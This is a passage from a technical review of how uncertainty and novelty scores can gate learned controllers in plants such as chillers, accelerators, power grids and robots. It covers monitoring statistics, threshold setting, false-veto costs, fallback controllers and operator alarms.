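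*Multi-PCA based Fault Detection Model Combined with Prior knowledge of HVAC* (2019) applies the charts to heating and cooling equipment and reports that faults usually show up in *Q*. It also uses a combined index that divides each statistic by its own limit and adds the results. In *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), the charts monitor a simulated reactor and distillation column and flag faults for AI agents to handle. The charts track 42 quantities, including the controllers' outputs, so they cover actions as well as states.

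An autoencoder is a nonlinear version of the same idea. One network *f* compresses the readings to a few numbers, and a second network *g* reconstructs the readings from them. The novelty score is the reconstruction error ‖*x* − *g*(*f*(*x*))‖², which corresponds to *Q*. The distance between the compressed numbers and their usual values corresponds to *T*². *Toward a Better Monitoring Statistic for Profile Monitoring via Variational Autoencoders* (2019) works out this correspondence for variational autoencoders, which represent each input as a probability distribution over the compressed numbers. However, a flexible autoencoder can reconstruct some unfamiliar inputs well enough that their novelty scores are low.

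### Switching controllers on a particle accelerator

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) proposed a gate of this type for a particle accelerator. A learned controller sets the strengths of 22 focusing magnets along a section of beamline. If the settings are bad, the beam widens and hits the pipe wall. The fallback is extremum seeking, which needs no model. It keeps varying the settings slightly and moves them in whatever direction improves a measured score. This works even as the machine changes, but with 22 magnets it can be slow and can get stuck at a mediocre setting.

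The gate's input is the beam's profile, which is its width and slope in two directions at 4,000 points, or 16,000 numbers. A variational autoencoder compresses these to three. The learned controller acts if the squared Mahalanobis distance of these three numbers from the reference distribution is at most τ, and otherwise extremum seeking does. Saxena and Scheinker trained the autoencoder on 680,000 simulated profiles, made by randomly varying the magnet strengths around one expert-tuned setting. An earlier version that compressed the profiles to two numbers reconstructed them badly, and its compressed data were far from normally distributed, which would have made the Mahalanobis distance inaccurate.

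The test was also a simulation. It compared 8,192 ordinary profiles with 128 profiles from a run in which one magnet gradually moved a metre along the beamline, which never happened in training. The ordinary profiles formed a compact cloud, and the others moved out of it, with both the distance and the reconstruction error rising as the magnet moved. The autoencoder never received the magnet's position, so the beam measurements alone were enough to reveal the change.

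This result is encouraging, but the gate is still largely untested. Saxena and Scheinker don't report a value for τ or the rates of false vetoes and missed hazards, and they leave testing the complete switching system to future work. The 128 profiles all come from one movement of one magnet, so they represent only one fault.

It is also unclear whether the reported distances are squared. They run from roughly 2 to 4 in the central part of the cloud and from 5 to 6 for the displaced magnet. If they are squared, as in the switching rule, 11 to 17% of draws from the reference distribution, a three-dimensional standard normal, would lie as far out as the displaced magnet, and the gate would make many false vetoes. If they are plain distances, only about one draw in 65,000 would reach 5, but the ordinary profiles would then lie further out than they should, since only 26% of draws exceed 2. That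 is possible, because the training gave little weight to the term that pulls the compressed numbers towards the standard normal. Either way, engineers would have to set τ from measured distances rather than from the standard normal, and Saxena and Scheinker propose using the training distances.

The learned controller was trained on several beamline configurations with random starting beams, whereas the autoencoder was trained only on variations around one expert setting. The gate could therefore give a high novelty score to a profile that was common in the controller's training. To support the first premise, a novelty score has to measure distance from the data used to train the controller.

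### Comparing the prediction with what happened

A transition score measures how far the plant's behavior differs from what the model predicted. The simplest version is the one-step prediction error, ‖*s*′ − *ŝ*′‖², where *ŝ*′ is the predicted next state. This score can detect an error that all the networks share. In the earlier example of a crowd that no sensor counted, the prediction error was 1.6°F, eight times the spread.

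A large error can also mean that the step was always hard to predict. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct for this with a second model that runs backwards. Given the next state and the action, it estimates the state before. Their score starts from the contrast

log *q*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − log *r*(*s* | *s*′, *a*),

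where *q* is the probability density from the forward model and *r* the one from the backward model. If a step is simply hard to predict, both terms should be low and the difference should stay near normal. The method measures how far the contrast lies from its usual value at that point in a run, and averages the last 20 results.

They tested this on six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and several walking robots, with ten separately trained controllers for each. The main comparison used four faults that worked in every task: sensor noise, sensor dropout, a sudden shift in the readings and a stuck actuator. They paired each faulty run with a fault-free run that used the same random seed, and compared scores only from the same moment in both. The table's accuracy measure, AUROC, is the probability that a faulty step scores higher than a fault-free one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

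| Score | What it examines | AUROC, four shared faults | AUROC, gradual drift (lander) | Average delay, four shared faults (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | state | 0.827 | 0.533 | 53.1 |
| Kernel density | state | 0.715 | 0.556 | 47.2 |
| Autoencoder error | state | 0.861 | 0.552 | 30.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | state and action | 0.862 | 0.513 | 59.9 |
| Ensemble disagreement | state and action | 0.864 | 0.526 | 27.1 |
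| Prediction error, one model | transition | 0.911 | 0.633 | 11.8 |
| Prediction error, ensemble | transition | 0.917 | 0.729 | 12.5 |
| Forward–backward contrast | transition | 0.958 | 0.724 | 11.1 |

The contrast ranked first, but apparently not because of the backward model. Mittag and colleagues also tested the forward model alone, with the same calibration and averaging. The two versions did not differ significantly in AUROC, but the forward-only version raised the alarm 2.2 steps sooner and did slightly better on a related measure of precision. They recommend the forward-only version. Most of the measured gain came from averaging, which added 0.040 at medium fault severity, while taking the action into account added 0.010. The rival prediction-error scores were not averaged, which probably explains part of the gap in the table.

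The general result is more useful for a plant: scores that check the outcome beat scores that check only familiarity. But three of the four faults altered only the recorded readings, after the run, so the controller never reacted to them. The calibration also relies on runs that all start at step zero, while a cooling plant never restarts its day from the same state. An engineer would need a different reference, such as the usual score for that hour and outdoor temperature.

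That correction is worth making because scores tend to rise and fall during normal operation. Mittag and colleagues treated fault-free runs as if a fault had begun a third of the way through, and eight of the fifteen methods they compared "detected" it. In a building, a score that is always higher in the afternoon would seem to detect any fault that began at noon.

### Too many sensors

Distance becomes less informative as the number of sensors grows. With two independent, standardised sensors, the distance between two random readings averages 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.9, so some readings are close neighbours and others are not. With 50 sensors, as many as BCOOLER read, the average is about 10 and the standard deviation about 1, so a reading's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than the rest. Correlation between real sensors reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

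The tests by Mittag and colleagues fit this pattern. The kernel density estimate did better than the Mahalanobis distance on the two tasks with six and eight measurements, but worse on the four tasks with 17 to 128. On one of these, the humanoid robot with 45 measurements, it scored 0.666 against 0.959.

The Mahalanobis distance scales better, but with many sensors and limited data, some directions look almost constant by chance, and the formula divides by their tiny variances, which makes the score unstable. In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), this score detected every unfamiliar case at all thresholds but was prone to overfitting the data used to calibrate it. Regularisation reduced the instability but also blurred the distinctions between cases. In the chiller example, setting λ to 0.1 lowers the suspicious pair's score from 45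 to 22.5 but barely changes an ordinary pair's, so the gap between them narrows.

A single faulty sensor can also go undetected when *d*² sums over many sensors. Suppose that 50 independent sensors are normal except for one that is five standard deviations off. The expected *d*² is 49 + 25 = 74, which is under the 99% limit of 76, even though that sensor would be far over its limit if checked alone. Compressing the readings first, as the accelerator gate does, shortens the sum but may discard the direction in which the fault lies, which is a good reason to keep the reconstruction error alongside the distance.

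### Change too slow to notice

When a condenser fouls gradually, the plant changes little from one day to the next. The table shows that such gradual change is hard to detect. On the lander with gradually changing dynamics, every score based only on states and actions was close to chance. The ensemble's prediction error did better there, at 0.729, and reached 0.894 on a swinging two-link arm.

The classical remedy is to add up small deviations. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, follows the rule

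*gₜ* = max(0, *gₜ*₋₁ + *eₜ* − ν − *k*),

where *eₜ* is an error or reading, ν its normal average and *k* a small allowance. Suppose that the errors are independent and normal, and that fouling raises their average by half a standard deviation. An alarm on any single error more than three standard deviations above the old average takes about 160 steps to go off, and gives a false alarm every 740 steps or so without fouling. A CUSUM with *k* at a quarter of a standard deviation and a limit of ten needs about 40 steps, with a false alarm roughly every 2,000.

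The method performed much worse in practice. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, CUSUM scored 0.501 on the lander's gradual drift and 0.428 on the arm's, and it took an average of 182.5 steps to raise an alarm over the four shared faults. Their version added up deviations in the states, which stay above or below average for long stretches of ordinary operation, as a plant's temperatures would during a week of hot weather. Adding up prediction errors should work better because the model already accounts for the weather. The benefit from averaging the transition scores is consistent with this.

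Regularly refitting the reference data, a common response to sensor drift, makes this problem worse. If "normal" means the last month, a condenser can foul over several years without ever looking unusual.

### False alarms on a humanoid robot

A score that ranks situations well can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds at the 95th percentile of fault-free scores, so about 5% of ordinary steps triggered an alarm. At that false-alarm rate, a gate on a controller that decides every five minutes would wrongly veto about 14 of its 288 daily decisions.

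*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. Its monitor checks a walking humanoid robot 50 times a second, or 30,000 times in a ten-minute run. If the checks were independent, keeping the chance of any false alarm during such a run at 0.5% would require a false-alarm rate of about one in six million per check. *RAPT* therefore counts false alarms per run instead of per step.

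The monitor learns normal movement in simulation and scores each sensor channel by how improbable its reading is. It raises an alarm if any channel exceeds its highest calibration score by more than five standard deviations, or if the average over all channels exceeds its own calibration maximum by more than three. The calibration data are three one-minute runs on the real robot. These provide only 9,000 checks, far too few to measure a rate of one in millions, so the rule adds a wide margin to the highest value seen. Scoring the channels separately raised the detection rate by 14.3% compared with using the average alone, since most faults affected only a few channels.

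In simulation, with false alarms limited to 0.5% of runs, the monitor caught 72% of faults and the best competing method caught 38%. Their AUROC scores were closer, 0.92 and 0.77. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, so it does not show how badly the other methods did at the strict threshold a real robot needs.

On the physical robot, the monitor and a simple range check on the readings together caught 56 of 63 faulty runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal runs. The monitor alone caught 54. Some of the normal runs took place a day after calibration, and the false alarm came in a deliberately difficult ten-minute run. Fifteen runs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, since one false alarm in 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 32%. Munn and colleagues acknowledge that more cautious thresholds cause the monitor to detect some faults later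 and miss others.

A simpler way to cut false alarms is to wait for confirmation. The monitor used by Vyas and Mercangöz reports a fault only after three flagged samples in a row. If each sample had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million. Consecutive readings in a plant are usually similar, so the real improvement is smaller. Waiting also gives a real fault more time to affect the plant.

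### Finding out after the action

The best-performing scores in these tests are computed from an action's outcome, so a gate that uses them can't block that action. After the valve sticks, the controller sends 44°F as usual, and the prediction error rises only once the water has warmed. The gate can block the next action at the earliest. That will often be soon enough in a cooling plant, where decisions come every five minutes and temperatures move slowly, but it will be too late in a plant that can leave its recoverable region in a single step.

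Strict thresholds add to the delay. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), an earlier benchmark, set the alarm threshold for the ensemble's prediction error at the highest value seen in fault-free validation data. That score had the best AUROC of the eight methods on the lunar lander, but it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a maximum of 334. For a sudden change in the dynamics, it had an AUROC of 0.927 and took 297 steps, while a score based on averages and other statistics over a moving window had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 steps.

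So a gate also needs to check the state and action beforehand, even though such checks are weaker. Process engineers have built such a check into the choice of action. *Latent Variable based Model Predictive Control* (Laurí, Sanchis and colleagues, 2013) and *Model predictive control for batch processes* (2014) address whether a predictive controller's own forecasts are valid. The 2014 method adds validity indicators to the optimisation as constraints, so the optimiser searches only where the model's predictions should hold. If the indicators are quadratic, as *T*² and *Q* are, standard solvers can handle the problem efficiently. In a fermentation example, the constraints improved performance and made the controller easier to tune.

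Such a constraint would have ruled out 50°F water at noon before anyone tried it, even if that setting was safe and cheaper to run.

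## Where to set the threshold and what replaces a vetoed action

A gate that always vetoed 50°F water at noon would be right on some days and wrong on others. The scores estimate the models' epistemic uncertainty. A veto makes the plant safer only if that uncertainty also tends to accompany danger and the fallback is safer than the action it replaces. The right threshold depends on how far these second and third premises hold.

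### Unfamiliar actions and harmful ones

An action can be familiar or unfamiliar and, separately, harmless or harmful. A chilled-water plant can produce all four combinations:

| Combination | Example | Result with a gate on novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, harmless | 44°F water on an ordinary weekday | The action rightly goes through |
| Unfamiliar, harmless | 50°F water at noon on a weekday when most of the staff are at home | False veto |
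| Unfamiliar, harmful | 50°F water at noon with the biggest crowd on record | Correct veto |
| Familiar, harmful | Switching a chiller off and on ten times a day, as the old rules always did, which wears out its compressor | Missed hazard |

The chiller switching is the hardest case because the training data already contains the harmful switching. The more often the old rules switched the chiller, the more familiar the switching looks. An ensemble doesn't help either, because its members may agree on the correct water temperature, but nobody trained them to predict compressor wear.

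Robots have the same problem. *EqC* (2026) points out that an adaptable robot may cope well with an unfamiliar scene, so a novelty detector can make people take over from a robot that was doing fine. It adds that robots can fail in ordinary scenes, when grips slip and small errors add up. The paper therefore evaluates its detector only against whether the robot went on to fail.

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) used image classifiers to test how much a perfect novelty detector would miss. They combined three standard image collections with sets of unfamiliar images, some showing new kinds of object, some altered (by brightening or blurring, for example) and some designed to fool the classifier. Because they had built these sets, they knew which images were unfamiliar and could simulate a detector that never made a mistake.

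When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, this perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most of the tests, because the classifier also made errors on ordinary images. The detector did worse with altered images, where it also rejected many correct answers. At one level of brightening, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so rejecting every brightened image would have rejected four correct answers for each error. A plant's sensor readings are very different from photographs, but there too models make errors inside their training data as well as outside it.

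Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, and *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, uses the same standard. Guérin and colleagues also found that removing the images the classifier got wrong from the monitor's reference data raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with no real loss of precision. The equivalent in a plant would be to leave out the hours when the model's predictions were far off or the plant broke a limit. This could even help with the chiller switching, if an engineer recognises the switching as harmful.

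### The cost of false vetoes and missed hazards

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Let π be the share of proposed actions that are harmful, *d* the share of those that the gate vetoes, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it vetoes by mistake. The share of vetoes that stop something harmful is

π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*f*).

Suppose a controller proposes an action every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and about one action a month, or one in 8,640, is harmful. Suppose also that the gate catches 90% of the harmful actions.

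| False-veto rate | False vetoes | Vetoes that stop something harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 a day | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3 a day | 1% |
| 0.1% | 2 a week | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1 a month | 51% |

At a false-veto rate of 1%, about 96 in 97 vetoes are false. For half of them to be right, the rate has to be about one in 10,000, which is hard to measure. To be 95% confident of that rate, engineers would need around 30,000 harmless decisions in a row without a false veto, or more than three months of operation, assuming the decisions are independent. In practice vetoes cluster, so a rate of 1% could mean that every decision is falsely vetoed on one day in a hundred, rather than three every day.

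Even so, a gate whose vetoes are mostly false can be worth having if each veto is cheap. Suppose a veto costs $20 in extra electricity, and a harmful action trips the chillers and costs $20,000. In a month the gate makes 87 vetoes, which cost about $1,750, and prevents 0.9 trips, which would have cost $18,000.

Now suppose the fallback itself trips the chillers in 1% of the cases where it takes over, perhaps because its designers never planned for those conditions. This adds 0.87 trips a month, or about $17,500, and the gate now loses money. When hazards are rare, a fallback failure rate too low to notice in ordinary operation can cancel the gate's whole benefit.

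In general, a veto pays if

*p* > *q* + *c*/*L*,

where *p* is the probability that the proposed action causes a failure, *q* the probability that the fallback does, *c* the extra running cost of the fallback and *L* the cost of a failure. In the example *c*/*L* is only 0.1%, so almost everything depends on whether *p* is larger than *q*. An uncertainty score is at best a rough stand-in for *p* and contains no information about *q*.

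### A threshold based on states where the policy did badly

Engineers can set the threshold to fix either the rate of false vetoes or the rate of missed hazards. *SAFE-CHEM* fixes the rate of false vetoes by setting the threshold at a quantile of the scores from successful runs. That rate holds at least while conditions stay the same, but the rate of missed hazards remains unknown. Zhang instead fixes the rate of missed hazards.

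The main test used a simulated low-voltage network with 907 connection points, where the learned controller set the output of 102 generators and 13 batteries, among other devices. Zhang first set aside states that had played no part in training. For each one, the method compares the learned controller's results from that point on with those of a reference policy treated as optimal:

Δ*C* = max(0, constraint cost of the learned controller − constraint cost of the reference)

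Δ*R* = max(0, reward of the reference − reward of the learned controller).

The constraint cost sums voltage violations and line overloads, plus a large penalty if the power-flow calculation finds no solution. The reward is the negative of the operating cost. A state counts as critical if the learned controller does much worse than the reference on these measures. In the experiment, the gap had to be three times what Zhang regarded as acceptable.

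The last step is to compute the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty for the learned controller's action in every critical state and set the threshold at a low quantile of these scores. With a miss tolerance of 10%, about 90% of the critical states score at or above the threshold and trigger the fallback. Zhang repeated this for each trained ensemble because raw scores from different ensembles aren't comparable.

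The quantile needs to be chosen carefully when there are few critical states. If the threshold is the *k*-th lowest of *n* critical scores, a new critical state from the same population falls below it with a probability of at most *k*/(*n* + 1). To guarantee a miss rate of at most ε, an engineer therefore needs *k* ≤ ε(*n* + 1). With 50 critical states and a maximum miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. Guaranteeing 10% requires at least nine critical states, and guaranteeing 1% requires at least 99. That is a lot of bad outcomes for a real plant to have on record, so engineers are likely to get critical states from a simulator.

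The correction comes from conformal prediction. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses it to decide when a fallback should take over from a robot that might spill a bottle. The conformal guarantee requires the calibration cases and later cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Zhang's critical states came from invented load surges, price spikes and similar events, so the guarantee covers more events of that kind but not necessarily a real storm. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) instead adjusts the threshold during operation, based on observed prediction errors.

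### Detecting strange days and ranking bad ones

Zhang compared the ensemble with four novelty scores on two tasks: telling unfamiliar episodes from ordinary ones, and ranking the unfamiliar episodes by how badly the learned controller did. Zhang used rank correlation to measure performance on the second task.

| Score | Detecting unfamiliar episodes (AUROC) | Correlation with lost reward | Correlation with extra constraint cost |
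|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.971–0.986 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Kernel density | 0.977 | −0.17 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.976 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.973 | −0.22 | 0.04 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.967 | −0.16 | 0.08 |

All the scores were almost equally good at detection, so an engineer who considered only detection would probably choose the one that needs the least compute. But the novelty scores were useless for ranking episodes. If anything, lost reward and constraint cost were slightly lower in the episodes they rated as strangest. The result is clearer for lost reward, because the novelty scores' correlations with constraint cost varied by about 0.3 between trained models.

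The likely reason is that the ensemble's members predict the return, which is the future reward minus a penalty for broken limits, so they disagree strongly only if the missing knowledge could affect the result. A novelty score treats every departure from the data alike. A day with an odd pattern of light demand is unfamiliar but easy to manage, and a few such days would be enough to produce a weak negative correlation. Zhang didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the second premise depends partly on what the ensemble predicts, and an ensemble that predicts harm is a better basis for a gate than one that predicts inconsequential sensor readings.

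### When the fallback does most of the work

Zhang then ran the complete gate, with an optimiser as the fallback:

| Miss tolerance | Episodes sent to the fallback | Critical constraint-cost gap removed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The gap is the learned controller's extra constraint cost relative to the reference in the critical states. At the 10% tolerance, the fallback also removed 90.7% of the gap in reward.

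A gate that picked episodes at random at the same rates would remove 75.8% of the gap at the stricter setting and 61.5% at the looser one, assuming the optimiser closes the whole gap wherever it takes over. The score therefore adds about 18 and 26 percentage points, respectively. This gain is real but much smaller than the 94% total reduction at the stricter setting.

A learned controller may save little money once it is gated. If it cuts operating costs by 10% whenever it runs, but runs in only 24% of episodes, the overall saving is 2.4%, before the cost of training and maintaining the models. In Zhang's network there may be no saving. A conventional predictive controller, which Zhang ran offline for comparison, broke no limits and had an average reward of −16.53. The learned controller's average was −17.58 in one of the reported settings, which is an operating cost about 6% higher.

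Three points favour the learned controller. The test episodes appear to have been mostly unusual days, and the fallback should be needed less on normal ones. At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar episodes, the ensemble flagged only 6 to 8% of ordinary ones. A neural network computes an action much faster than an optimiser can, although Zhang gives no solving times. The fallback considers only a single time step, so it does not account for the benefit of saving a battery's charge for the evening peak, which a learned controller can be trained to do.

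Comparing the gated controller with the fallback running alone would show whether the plant benefits from the learned controller. A gate can make a learned controller much safer and still leave the plant no better off than it was with the old controller.

The third premise would also be weaker in practice than it looks in this experiment. Apart from some simplification, the optimiser's equations describe the same network that the simulator uses, whereas real operators know their lines and transformers less exactly. If a day is unusual because a cable has degraded, the optimiser's equations are wrong too. Zhang also tested the score on manipulated sensor readings, which could mislead the fallback as well if it depends on the same sensors.

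### What can take over after a veto

A controller that searches over many actions can often use the next-best candidate if its first choice is vetoed. Ding, An and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe and Data-efficient Model-based Reinforcement Learning System for HVAC Control*, built such a controller for a simulated five-zone office. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose predicted variance grows where data are sparse. The controller drops every plan whose first action is too uncertain and penalises uncertainty when choosing among the rest. If no plan is left, a default controller takes over. Ding and colleagues set the threshold by comparing the model's predicted uncertainty with its actual errors on historical data.

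In simulations for three cities, this system averaged 12% fewer comfort violations than other model-based learned controllers, with similar energy use. Both the better model and the gate contributed to that result. The next-best candidate also has a weakness as a fallback, because it comes from the same model as the vetoed action. If the model is wrong about how fast the building warms up, its predictions for both actions will be wrong.

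A smaller step depends less on the model. If the water is at 44°F and the controller proposes 50°F, the gate could allow 45°F and check the plant's response. This works well if harm grows gradually with the size of the change and the plant reacts quickly enough to show it. It doesn't work for a chiller that can only be on or off.

A related method mixes the two controllers' outputs. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) does this to avoid sudden transitions. With a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the plant receives

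(1 − *w*) × learned action + *w* × fallback action,

and *w* rises as the plant approaches danger. The trouble is that a mixture of two safe actions can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average goes straight into it. Jäger and colleagues warn that the two controllers can cancel each other out, or hold the system at a point that neither was aiming for. A proof that the fallback is safe therefore doesn't cover the mixture.

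Holding the last setting is simpler still. It needs no model and causes no jump, but it becomes less safe as conditions change. Water at 48°F might suit a building at nine in the morning and be much too warm by noon, so a hold needs a time limit and another fallback for when it expires.

A conventional controller can run the plant for as long as necessary, and sometimes comes with a proof. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) combines a learned policy with a fallback that provably brings the system to a target region and keeps it there. At each step, the learned policy's value estimate helps decide which of the two acts. Under the paper's assumptions, the combination also reaches the target. This guarantee comes from the fallback, so it requires no proof about the learned policy. However, it covers only reaching the target, and the method neither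 detects nor prevents limit violations along the way, which may be the main concern in a plant.

Such proofs also depend on where the fallback starts. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) switches a standard industrial controller from learned settings to settings known to be stable, and its proof requires the initial deviation to be below a set bound.

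An optimiser like Zhang's can handle combinations of conditions that nobody wrote a rule for, but it needs accurate equations and must finish in time. Jäger and colleagues note that a maximum solving time is hard to guarantee for complicated systems, and that a solver may find no action that satisfies every constraint. An optimiser therefore needs its own simpler fallback.

None of this compares the vetoed action with its replacement, which the condition *p* > *q* + *c*/*L* requires. Malaniya and colleagues describe an earlier method, SAILR, that estimates the future constraint cost of both the proposed action and the backup policy's action, and replaces the proposal only if its cost is sufficiently higher. Such a gate would not replace a doubtful action with a worse one. However, its estimates are learned, so they could fail in the same unfamiliar conditions that made the gate necessary.

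### Switching without a jolt

Even a good fallback controller can disturb the plant when it takes over. Many industrial controllers set their output partly from a running total of past errors. If such a controller has been idle while another ran the plant, its total may not match the current state of the equipment. For example, if a valve is 60% open and the idle controller's total corresponds to 35%, the valve would abruptly close to 35% at the handover.

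The remedy is called bumpless transfer. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) describes a version in which each controller calculates only a change to the output and adds it to a shared total. The new controller therefore starts from 60% and moves the valve gradually. In the paper's experiment, transfers between manual control and two automatic controllers were smooth, both in steady conditions and during a change.

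Frequent switching is a separate problem. *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020) warns that switching between two controllers can make a plant unstable even if each is stable alone. In an invented example, let *x*₁ be the error in a plant's temperature and *x*₂ the error in its flow, in suitable units. In one time step, controller A turns the errors (*x*₁, *x*₂) into (2*x*₂, 0), and controller B turns them into (0, 2*x*₁). Either controller alone removes both errors within two steps. But if the controllers alternate, starting with B and errors of (1, 0), the errors become (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and (16, 0), doubling at every step.

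Both errors disappear if each controller stays in charge for at least two steps. This minimum period is called the dwell time. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) defines it as the time a system needs to settle under one controller before another takes over. A looser version sets a minimum only for the average time between switches, which allows an occasional quick switch.

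An uncertainty gate can easily cause rapid switching between the learned controller and its fallback. The fallback brings the plant back to familiar conditions, the uncertainty score drops, and the learned controller takes over and moves the plant toward the same unfamiliar setting. With a decision every five minutes, this could happen dozens of times a day and wear out pumps and compressors.

Besides a dwell time, engineers can use two thresholds (hysteresis). The gate might veto at a score above 1.0 but return control only once the score is below 0.8. Jäger and colleagues apply the idea to the state of the system. Instead of waiting a fixed time, their mobile robot returns to its learned controller only when it is well inside a region where the fallback is known to be stable. Both methods keep the fallback running longer than the score alone requires, so every false veto does more harm.

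### States from which no fallback can recover

A veto can also come too late, after the plant has left the states it can recover from. Suppose chilled water has to stay below 45°F, a standby chiller takes ten minutes to start, and the water warms by 0.1°F a minute until it does. Once the water is above 44°F, the chiller can't start in time to keep it under the limit. The controller decides only every five minutes, and the water can warm by 0.5°F between decisions, so the fallback has to take over at 43.5°F.

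An uncertainty gate has no such line built in. A series of familiar actions with low uncertainty scores could let the water reach 44.3°F, and if the first veto comes then, the fallback fails however good it is. This would be counted as a failure of the fallback, although the cause was the gate's late veto.

The solution is to check recoverability as well as uncertainty. Before allowing an action, Jäger and colleagues predict the state it would lead to and check whether at least one of several fallback controllers could recover from that state. Having several fallbacks enlarges the set of allowed states, because each can recover from some states that the others can't. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average on their robot. Most of the effort goes into working out the recoverable regions beforehand, which requires a reliable model of the plant under each fallback.

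### Raising an alarm to an operator

A person can use information that no sensor provides, such as a phone call about a broken pump, but is slow and can deal with only so many interruptions. A power-network competition counted those interruptions against the controllers that caused them. RTE, which runs the French transmission grid, started a series of contests for learned controllers in 2019. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) surveys the methods that came out of them. The 2021 contest asked controllers to warn an operator when they were unlikely to cope (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021, *Learning to run a power network with trust*).

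The controllers ran a simulated grid in five-minute steps through 24 test scenarios of up to a week each. About once a day, an opponent program disconnected a power line for several hours. Each alarm used one unit of an attention budget, which stood for the operator's time. The budget grew by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of three, so a controller that had used it all had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the grid failed, because an operator would not have had time to study the problem after a later alarm, and an earlier one would have been too vague. A controller scored 100 points on the alarm measure for getting through a scenario and lost 200 for failing without a valid alarm.

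At 288 decisions a day, this budget allows alarms on about 0.5% of them. A gate with a 1% false-veto rate would produce almost twice that many alarms from false vetoes alone.

The two best controllers each got through 16 of the 24 scenarios. In the eight scenarios each failed, the winner gave a valid alarm five times and the runner-up four times. The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 alarms for five useful warnings, although some of the others may have preceded problems it then solved. The runner-up raised more alarms and had less than one unit left 10% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the winner. In one scenario, the runner-up spent its last unit more than an hour before the grid failed, so it could not give a valid warning.

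Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that raised an alarm if one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. They paired it with a passive controller that did nothing and with an active one that simulated many possible remedies. Both controllers failed in all 24 month-long scenarios. The rule gave valid warnings in 14 scenarios for the passive controller but only 10 for the active one, because it wasted the budget on alarms about overloads that the active controller then fixed. Adding a simulation of further line failures raised these numbers to 21 and 13. Failures are harder to predict from the state of the plant alone when the controller is better at solving ordinary problems.

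This is useful evidence about alarms but only indirect evidence about uncertainty gates. The best controllers relied largely on simulations and overload rules to decide when to raise an alarm, and no human operator took part. Two years later, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reported that the best controllers still failed more than 30% of the test scenarios and that alarms based on confidence were no more successful.

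In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its Australian and other allied counterparts ask owners to give every AI-enabled process a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. The agencies also ask owners to plan how to bypass or replace a failed AI system without disrupting critical operations, and to include such failures in their existing safety and emergency procedures. They advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, but warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The plant therefore needs a fallback besides the operator to keep it under control while the operator works out what is going on.

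CISA and its counterparts warn that alarm errors can cause unnecessary shutdowns or safety incidents, and that they distract operators and lead to further human error. Owners should know how the number of false positives compares with the base rate of true ones, the calculation that gave 96 false vetoes out of 97. The agencies also warn that people who rely on AI lose the skills to run equipment by hand, and recommend training to maintain those skills. Training matters more as a gate improves, because an operator who has to take over only once or twice a year gets almost no practice from doing so.

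## Confidence gates in building and data-centre cooling

Cooling plants are the best-documented real-world use of confidence gates on learned controllers. They are a fairly easy place to try one because temperatures change slowly, logs are plentiful and the old controller can take over. But engineers have published much more about the energy these systems save than about what the gates do. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, finds more generally that evidence from deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms.

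### Google's data centres

Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, described a system that recommended settings to Google's operators. One ensemble of neural networks, trained on logs from thousands of sensors, predicted the ratio of the building's total energy use to the energy use of its computers. Two more ensembles predicted the temperature and pressure over the next hour. The system used these predictions to simulate the recommended actions and check that none would break an operating limit.

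This design separates the models that choose an action from the models that check it, so an overly optimistic energy prediction can't by itself get a dangerous action through. An unmeasured condition could still mislead all three ensembles. Evans and Gao don't mention using the spread of the predictions, so the check may have compared only the predicted values with the limits. In that case, it would not be a confidence gate. Operators made the last check by vetting the recommendations before carrying them out.

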